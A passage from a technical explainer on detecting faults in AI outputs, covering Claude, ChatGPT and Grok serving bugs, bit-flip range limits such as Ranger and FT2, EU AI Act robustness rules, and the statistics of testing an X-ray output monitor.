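An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, because parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 40.04% and 39.98% round to the same value in the 16-bit format, so different parts could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 when it deployed what it believed was a proper fix. Removing the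 workaround exposed the compiler fault.

An engineer can check the fast method by taking the probabilities from a request, finding the top tokens with a slower method known to be correct, and comparing the results. This doesn't require a person to judge the answer. Anthropic's engineers demonstrated the fault in a similar way, with a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors.

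Running the comparison under the right conditions is harder. The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and certain batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). It also changed with the operations before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. A check inside the program could therefore make the fault disappear while the check ran. It would be safer to save a sample of inputs and results from production and compare them elsewhere, though saving them also changes the program slightly.

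Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with the exact one, which had become fast enough to use all the time. This is better than keeping the approximate method and monitoring it.

### Why the existing tests missed the faults

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety tests, checked some outputs by hand and released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray token breaks a line of code and Claude then repairs it, a benchmark that grades only the final program records a success, even though the user may have noticed the mistake and lost time over it.

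Random variation was another problem. Suppose graders normally find 1% of answers bad. A fault affects 0.8% of requests and spoils an extra tenth of those, so the overall rate rises to 1.08%. The number of graded answers needed for the increase to equal three standard deviations is

n = 9 × p(1 − p) / d² = 9 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0008² ≈ 140,000,

where p is the normal rate and d is the increase. In a test with 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 0.31 percentage points, four times the increase that the test is supposed to detect. If the fault affected 16% of requests, as in the worst hour, the rate would rise to 2.6% and about 350 graded answers would be enough.

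A reliable test would need more than 140,000 answers. With that many, the signal is three standard deviations on average, so about half the tests would fall short of the threshold. The formula also treats the answers as independent, but with sticky routing, ten answers from one conversation all come from the same kind of server and provide much less information than ten from different conversations.

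Grouping the results by server would make the bad answers much easier to detect. In this example, 11% of the answers from the wrong servers are bad, so 100 graded answers from those servers would include about 11 bad ones instead of one. Grouping would also cause more false alarms. A company that checks 1,000 groups every day with a threshold of three standard deviations would get about one false alarm a day by chance.

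Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not reported as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept the engineers from examining many of the bad replies they needed in order to reproduce the faults. Nabla faced a similar conflict over whether to keep recordings of medical visits.

The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load change, but Anthropic did not connect the two at first because it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes. In practice, users caught the problem when the monitors did not. Anthropic credits their reports with helping to isolate the faults and is developing tools to investigate such reports while protecting users' privacy.

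### Gibberish from ChatGPT and Grok

ChatGPT had a much more obvious fault in February 2024, when it produced text that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation on 20 February introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. Kernels, the small programs that carry out the model's calculations, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers.

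OpenAI announced an investigation at 23:40 UTC and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. It marked the incident resolved at 07:14 the next morning, though Gizmodo puts the resolution at 16:14 UTC (11:14 a.m. in New York). By either account, the incident ended less than a day after the first announcement, whereas Claude's routing fault lasted a month. People can notice gibberish without grading 140,000 answers. But OpenAI's log does not show how long the bug had been active before the investigation began.

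A test for unexpected characters would miss nonsense made of ordinary English words. A better test would be to compare the replies with a reference, which OpenAI could have produced by running the same requests on a GPU configuration known to be correct. A second language model could also score the replies by average log-probability, the measure that Whisper's code uses, and would give word salad a very low score.

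Some users of xAI's chatbot Grok received similar nonsense in August 2026. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and got a reply that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". Grok Lite users first noticed the problem on 19 August. The Grok account on X called it a "rare temporary generation glitch", but McKay points out that a chatbot is a poor source on its own malfunctions. *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (OECD, 2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists the problem as resolved.

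The cause does not seem to be public. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Grok's replies on X were unaffected and that refreshing the session often helped. Both details suggest, but do not prove, a fault in the serving software rather than a damaged model. The Grok account also told users that the official status page showed no incident. If so, xAI's monitoring either missed the fault or did not feed into the status page.

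### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had another run of quality complaints in spring 2026, and again its tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, while the serving software worked normally:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
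- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

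A drop of that size is easy to miss. By the same formula, detecting a fall in a model's success rate from 70% to 67% at three standard deviations takes about 2,100 graded tasks. The deletion bug was hard to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of those sessions. Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the program from those the public used (InfoQ, 2026).

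InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Such an audit, like the count of final digits on the electricity meters, can reveal a change without correct answers to compare with, but it cannot separate the effect of a bug from that of a deliberate change. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report.

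### Limits on values inside the network

Hardware can corrupt a model's output even if the software is correct. A particle from space or an unstable transistor can flip a single bit during a calculation. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent text, drifting meaning and abrupt failures among the possible results. Software faults produce similar symptoms, so an engineer cannot tell from the symptoms alone whether the hardware or the software is at fault.

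*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a defence that limits the values inside the network and takes little computation. Ranger relies on the fact that a small error in one neuron rarely changes the final answer. A flipped bit usually does serious harm only if it changes a value by a large amount, and the changed value is then likely to be outside the normal range.

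Ranger takes its limits for selected layers from the training data, as the box monitor for runway images does. It resets any value beyond a limit to that limit instead of raising an alarm. In one of the paper's examples, a fault turns a 2 into 1,026. If the layer's upper limit is 10, the next layer receives 10, which is still wrong but much less harmful.

Ranger combines a range check with an immediate fallback and does not repeat the calculation. Chen and colleagues wanted this design for cars, which may have only 33 milliseconds to process each camera image, too little time to run a 25.5-millisecond detector twice. In one test, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees. With Ranger, the result was 156.91 degrees.

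They flipped random bits thousands of times and counted how often this corrupted the output:

| Network | Faults that corrupted the output, without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% |

Dave benefited less because its last step magnifies small errors. None of the networks lost accuracy without faults, and the extra computation averaged 0.53%. These are excellent results for such a simple check, although the team used only ten inputs per network and left the final layer out of the fault tests.

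Language models are harder to protect. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Ranger on Llama2-7B with maths problems and found that it reduced the rate of corrupted answers by only 0.28%. Ranger mainly protects the layers around a network's activation functions, so it missed other layers where errors did a lot of damage. Measuring the limits in advance also took 4.7 to 217.5 hours on one GPU, and the people who run the model may not have the training data.

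Limits set from the wrong data can make a model less accurate. When Sun and colleagues set them using other collections of text, a model lost 1.09 to 1.81% of its correct answers with no hardware fault present. They compare this with the 0.92 to 3.03% of single-bit faults that corrupt an answer in an unprotected model, but that comparison understates the harm because bad limits affect every request, while hardware faults are rare. If one request in a million suffered a fault and 3% of those faults corrupted the answer, a billion requests would produce 30 corrupted answers. Limits that spoil 1% of answers would spoil 10 million. The test used only 50 questions, so the exact loss is uncertain, but even a far smaller loss would outweigh the benefit of the limits.

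FT2 records the range of values while the model produces the first token of a reply, widens that range somewhat, and applies it to the remaining tokens, so the limits do not have to be measured in advance. It covers the layers the researchers found critical. Across seven language models, it reduced corrupted answers by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time. The first token has no such protection, though the researchers found that faults there had little effect.

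These limits would probably not have stopped Claude's three faults. The compiler fault, for example, dropped the right token after the network had calculated its probability.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical uses may need some calculations to run twice. *FT-Transformer* (2025) measured a 62.5% overhead for duplicating the calculations in one part of a medium-sized language model, compared with 14.3% for selective limits on its values. Duplication works against random bit flips because the same flip is unlikely to happen twice. It would not have caught the ChatGPT bug if both runs had used the same faulty GPU configuration.

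## The EU AI Act: monitors as part of the robustness requirement

Uber, OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves which checks to run on their systems' outputs. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will require developers of high-risk AI systems to make those systems withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies. An output monitor is one way to do this, but the Act does not require one, and there is still no European standard on robustness.

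Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or pose a significant risk in a listed area, such as education, employment or law enforcement. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is an example of the second kind.

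Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that looks for broken bones in X-rays, and the system counts as a high-risk medical device. A monitor checks each result and sends suspicious ones to a radiologist.

### What Article 15(4) requires and what it permits

The relevant duty is in Article 15(4), which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full. In that text, "shall" creates a duty and "may" only gives permission.

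| Text | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4), first part | The system shall be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Technical and organisational measures shall be taken. | Duty |
| Article 15(4), second part | Robustness may be achieved through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. | Permission |
| Article 15(4), third part | If the system keeps learning after its release, the developer shall reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. | Duty |
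| Recital 75 | Solutions may include a way to stop safely after certain anomalies or outside set boundaries. | Example |

The X-ray company could therefore comply without a monitor. It might train the model on images from many more machines, or sell it only to hospitals whose machines it has tested. But it has to take some measures, and any monitor it relies on has to contribute to the resilience the first part requires.

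Article 15(4) mentions people and other systems as likely sources of errors, so a technician who uploads the wrong patient's image is as relevant as a model that overlooks a fracture. The article also requires organisational measures, which matter for monitors because their fallback is often a person. If the company's monitor sends images to a radiologist, somebody has to make sure one is on duty.

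### Stopping safely under Recital 75

Recital 75 comes closest to describing a monitor. According to the text of *Recital 75* published by the Future of Life Institute, technical solutions may include mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or it operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries".

The boundaries correspond to range checks, such as the limits on an aircraft's approach angle or the rule that a taxiing system could run only until 2:30 p.m. The anomalies could include a label that keeps changing or an image unlike the training data. In the X-ray system, a range check could reject images below a certain resolution, and an anomaly check could stop the analysis if the model found a wrist bone in a knee X-ray.

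The recital does not oblige anyone to build such a mechanism. An EU law begins with recitals that give the reasons for its articles, and the articles contain the obligations. Nolte and colleagues describe recitals as not strictly legally binding. A court can use Recital 75 to interpret an unclear phrase in Article 15, so a company could cite it to argue that its monitor counts as a robustness measure. A regulator would find it harder to argue that a company broke the law merely because it had no monitor. The recital's wording, "may include for instance", also presents stopping as one option among others.

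Stopping is also a poor fallback for some systems. A hospital can set an X-ray aside until a radiologist is free, but a drone will fall if its motors stop. The word "safely" in the recital covers this problem in principle, but the recital gives no method for solving it.

### How resilient is "as resilient as possible"?

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible, which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating the first as a general principle and the second as its more specific meaning. They add that other articles soften this requirement. Developers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, may balance the requirements against each other, and may leave an acceptable residual risk.

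This balancing is essential for monitors because "as resilient as possible", read literally, would favour the lowest possible alarm threshold. The X-ray monitor could send every image to the radiologist and never miss a failure, but the hospital would have no reason to buy the software. A sensible reading has to allow some missed failures in exchange for fewer false alarms. The Act gives no figure for either rate.

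Nolte and colleagues also criticise the Act for requiring systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle without defining consistent performance or specifying how to measure it. They suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency. For example, if one monitor catches 96%, 97% and 96% of errors in three successive months, and another catches 99%, 90% and 100%, both average 96.3%, but the second is much less consistent. The Act does not specify whether the second monitor's month at 90% is acceptable.

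Machine-learning researchers mostly test models, whereas the Act regulates whole systems, including sensors, user interfaces and the software that processes inputs and outputs. Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers must assess each component and then combine the results. On this reading, a monitor needs its own assessment. Combining the results is difficult because the model and the monitor may fail for the same reason. Nolte and colleagues mention such interdependencies as a challenge but offer no method for handling them.

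The choice of metric can hide a weak system. Researchers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy between clean and disturbed data, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. A monitor makes this problem worse. Suppose the X-ray model is right on 95 of 100 clean images and 70 of 100 noisy ones. The monitor raises no alarms on the clean images, but rejects 20 wrong results and 10 correct ones on the noisy images.

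- Among the 70 noisy images that the monitor accepts, 60 results are correct, or 86%. Accuracy seems to have fallen by 9 percentage points.
- Among all 100 noisy images, the system delivers a correct result for only 60. By this measure, the fall is 35 points.

Both figures are legitimate. The first matters to a doctor who relies on an accepted result, and the second to a hospital deciding how many radiologists it needs. Article 15(3) requires developers to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use but, as Nolte and colleagues point out, lets them choose the metric.

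The Act also separates accidents from attacks. Nolte and colleagues read robustness as protection against unintentional causes, and they read cybersecurity, in Article 15(5), as protection against deliberate ones. They note that the wording is slightly stricter for accidents, since systems need only be "resilient" to attacks, and suggest this is because developers have more control over accidental causes. A monitor usually cannot distinguish accidental causes from deliberate ones. If noise makes the X-ray model miss a fracture, the noise could come from an ageing detector or from someone who altered the image, and the missed fracture would fall under a different standard in each case.

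### The new deadlines

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products a year later. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It sets two later dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for judging creditworthiness
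- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as the X-ray software

The postponement is meant to give the standards time to become available, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). None of the eight main changes that the law firm Orrick lists in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) alters the robustness duty itself.

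Orrick explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 has to comply with the duty only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to one whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, though components whose failure would endanger people still count. A monitor that uses a neural network to prevent injuries could itself meet this definition and become a high-risk AI system. A fixed range check probably could not, because Nolte and colleagues treat software that only follows rules written by people as non-AI. This gives designers an odd incentive to choose the range check, which would still need testing as part of the larger system but would require less paperwork of its own.

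Article 15 affects cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Act places them in a group of products whose own safety laws take priority, and the EU is supposed to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The amendment moved machinery into the same group. A customer-service chatbot is usually not high-risk, so a shop whose chatbot invents a refund rule would not normally break Article 15.

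### A robustness standard without a draft

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but if a company follows one that the EU has listed, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A company that doesn't follow one has to make its own case that its monitor meets the requirement.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) then agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

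The robustness standard is much further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as Part 5 of a series, with the planned number EN 18229-5. The page shows no draft. DIN opened the project on 4 August 2026, along with a separate one for accuracy (Part 4).

Part 2 used to cover accuracy and robustness but now covers transparency, so the numbering is easy to get wrong. An older DIN page still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, above a summary about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the first three parts as logging, transparency and human oversight.

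The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, has progressed further. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that it was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. A record of every alarm would help someone investigating a monitor count its false alarms later. But a log cannot show which unflagged outputs were wrong. If the X-ray system misses a fracture and the monitor does not flag the error, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct output.

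The robustness standard may still be general when it arrives. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that standards covering all kinds of AI are unlikely to be enough, because the disturbances that matter depend on where and how people use a system. According to the paper, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then was highly generic and gave only an overview of methods for assessing neural networks. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025) covers statistical methods for such assessments and could be more useful for measuring error rates.

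Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting of the standards. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write them.

### A checklist that omits the miss rate

In the meantime, researchers have proposed their own ways of checking compliance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists checks drawn from standards, auditing manuals and research papers. Seven of the checks concern robustness. The list separates tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which confirm that a safeguard or procedure exists.

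| Check | Type | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | Exposure to extreme loads and rare situations |
| Drift detection | Test | A way to notice changes in the data, and the system's behaviour after them |
| Chaos engineering | Test | Resilience to faults injected under realistic conditions |
| Fail-over architecture | Control | Redundant components that keep the system working |
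| Red teaming | Test | Attempts to find weaknesses by attacking the system |
| Human fallback | Control | A mechanism that transfers control to a person after a failure |
| Model calibration | Test | Confidence scores that match actual performance |

None of the seven checks covers how many wrong outputs the monitor fails to flag. The chaos engineering check comes closest, since an assessor who injects 100 faults could easily count the alarms. But it covers only whether the company has tested resilience this way, so a company could inject faults and confirm that the system keeps running without counting the wrong outputs the monitor missed.

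The check for human fallback is even easier to pass. Uber's test car in Tempe had a driver who could take control at any time, so an assessor could have marked the check as passed. The driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. Under human oversight, Buscemi and colleagues also list a check on whether operators can supervise the system and step in. A serious assessment might have found the problem, but this check is also a control and does not include a measured response time.

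Measuring the model's calibration cannot replace measuring the monitor either. Suppose the X-ray model reports 90% confidence for every image and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a monitor that uses its confidence scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so the monitor's AUROC is 0.5. Another model might be poorly calibrated, reporting 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one, but a monitor that flags answers below 98.5% would catch every error with no false alarms.

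Buscemi and colleagues don't present the list as complete or compulsory, so the omission is not an error. Still, a company would be wrong to treat ticking every item as evidence that its monitor works.

### Aviation and functional safety

Aviation guidance is more explicit about monitors. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions in detail. The system should then monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions and its outputs within their expected performance limits, and tell the user about deviations. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning its approach to trustworthy AI into formal specifications.

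Like the ASTM standard for run-time assurance, EASA's approach treats monitoring as part of the design, whereas the AI Act leaves the choice to the developer. The difference is reasonable, since EASA deals with one industry and the Act covers uses from exam marking to medical devices. However, requiring a system to monitor its inputs does not by itself establish how many bad inputs the monitor misses.

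Another model comes from functional safety, the engineering discipline for equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report published in 2024, discusses both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI. The taxiing aircraft used the second arrangement. As a technical report, TR 5469 informs engineers but sets no requirements. The series meant to go further, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

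### A test plan for the X-ray monitor

A company that relies on a monitor under Article 15 could fill the gap with its own test. The plan below uses the X-ray system as an example, but most of it would also apply to a chatbot or a camera.

Before the test, the company has to decide which outputs count as failures. It might count a failure when the model misses a fracture that two radiologists have independently marked. False fractures in healthy bones need a separate count because they do a different kind of harm. The company also has to fix the monitor's alarm threshold in advance. If it adjusts the threshold until every failure in the test triggers an alarm, the result only shows how well the monitor fits those failures.

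Testers can inject faults to see how the monitor behaves in conditions worse than those that produce natural errors. They can add noise, rotate images, swap two patients' files or make the model return an empty result. They should also test failures of the monitor itself by freezing its input or switching it off. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so the surrounding software must treat its silence as a fault. A common solution is to have the monitor send a regular signal that it is still working.

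Missed failures and false alarms should be measured together, because a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. If a model gets 2% of images wrong, and its monitor catches 99% of those errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 29% of the alarms are real. In the measures used for the landing monitors, the safety gain is 1.98% of all images, the residual hazard is 0.02% and the availability cost is 4.9%.

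The fallback should be tested, because an alarm helps only if someone acts on it correctly and in time. If the monitor flags 99% of the model's errors and the radiologist corrects 80% of those, together they correct 79% of the errors (0.99 × 0.8). Raising the radiologist's success rate to 90% would add almost ten percentage points, while raising the monitor's detection rate to 99.9% would add less than one. The test should mix real alarms with false ones in realistic proportions, because a radiologist who has just dismissed several false alarms may take the next one less seriously.

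**Look for common causes.** The model and the monitor both depend on the same image. Nolte and colleagues mention a new X-ray machine as a typical cause of unfamiliar data, and it could mislead both components. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of failures on images from the old machines and 40% of those from a new one. If a tenth of all failures come from the new machine, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

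Testing with only images from the old machines would have given 1%. Testers can look for such problems by listing everything the two components share, such as the detector and the software that resizes images, and disturbing each in turn.

The company should repeat the test after updates, because Article 15(1) covers a system's whole lifecycle and a test describes only the version it was run on. A new model can make different mistakes, which may be harder for the old monitor to detect. A change in the hospital's equipment or software can also require a new test, even if the company has not changed anything.

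### Why 300 failures

The size of the test depends on the miss rate that the company wants to demonstrate. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the monitor would catch any one failure with a probability of 0.99, and n independent failures in a row with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The company needs this probability to be at most 5%:

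0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So the monitor must catch all of 299 failures, or about 300. If a monitor catches all n failures, its miss rate is probably below roughly 3/n.

A single missed failure does not make the test worthless, but the company then needs more failures to support the same statement:

| Missed in the test | Failures needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Failures needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
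|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company should choose the row before testing starts. If it begins with 299 failures and adds more whenever the monitor misses one, it gets several chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

Planning a test that allows no misses is risky even with a good monitor. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would catch all 299 failures only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% would still fail the test about one time in four. A company that expects a rate close to the limit needs a much larger test.

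The 300 cases must be images the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on 2% of images, the company needs about 15,000 images to find them. If two radiologists each spend a minute on every image, checking them all takes 500 hours of their time. The 14,700 images the model gets right are enough to measure a false alarm rate of 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

The company could save time by choosing difficult images. If the model gets 20% of them wrong, 1,500 images are enough to produce 300 failures, but the result then describes the monitor's performance on difficult images, which can differ greatly from its performance on ordinary ones. The box monitor for the runway detector caught about 20% of errors in clear images and only about 6% in images with the heaviest noise. Dividing the 300 failures equally among five kinds of fault also limits what the result shows. If the monitor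 catches them all, its miss rate on that mixture is probably below 1%, but the 60 failures of each kind only show that its miss rate for that kind is probably below about 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose the 300 failures come from only 30 patients, with ten images each. If the monitor recognises one patient's unusual bone structure, it will probably flag the other nine images as well. Statisticians often adjust for this with the formula

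effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 failures are worth only about 55 independent ones, enough to show a miss rate below roughly 5%. Repeating the same case has a similar effect, as when researchers ran each answer three times in the test of AWS's solver.

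A better model makes the monitor harder to test. If an update halves the X-ray model's error rate to 1%, the company needs 30,000 images to find 300 new failures. It can easily rerun the 300 images that the old version got wrong, but the new version will get some of them right. If it gets half of them right and the monitor catches the other 150, the company has shown that the monitor misses fewer than about 2% of the errors that both versions make, but it has learned nothing about the errors that only the new version makes.
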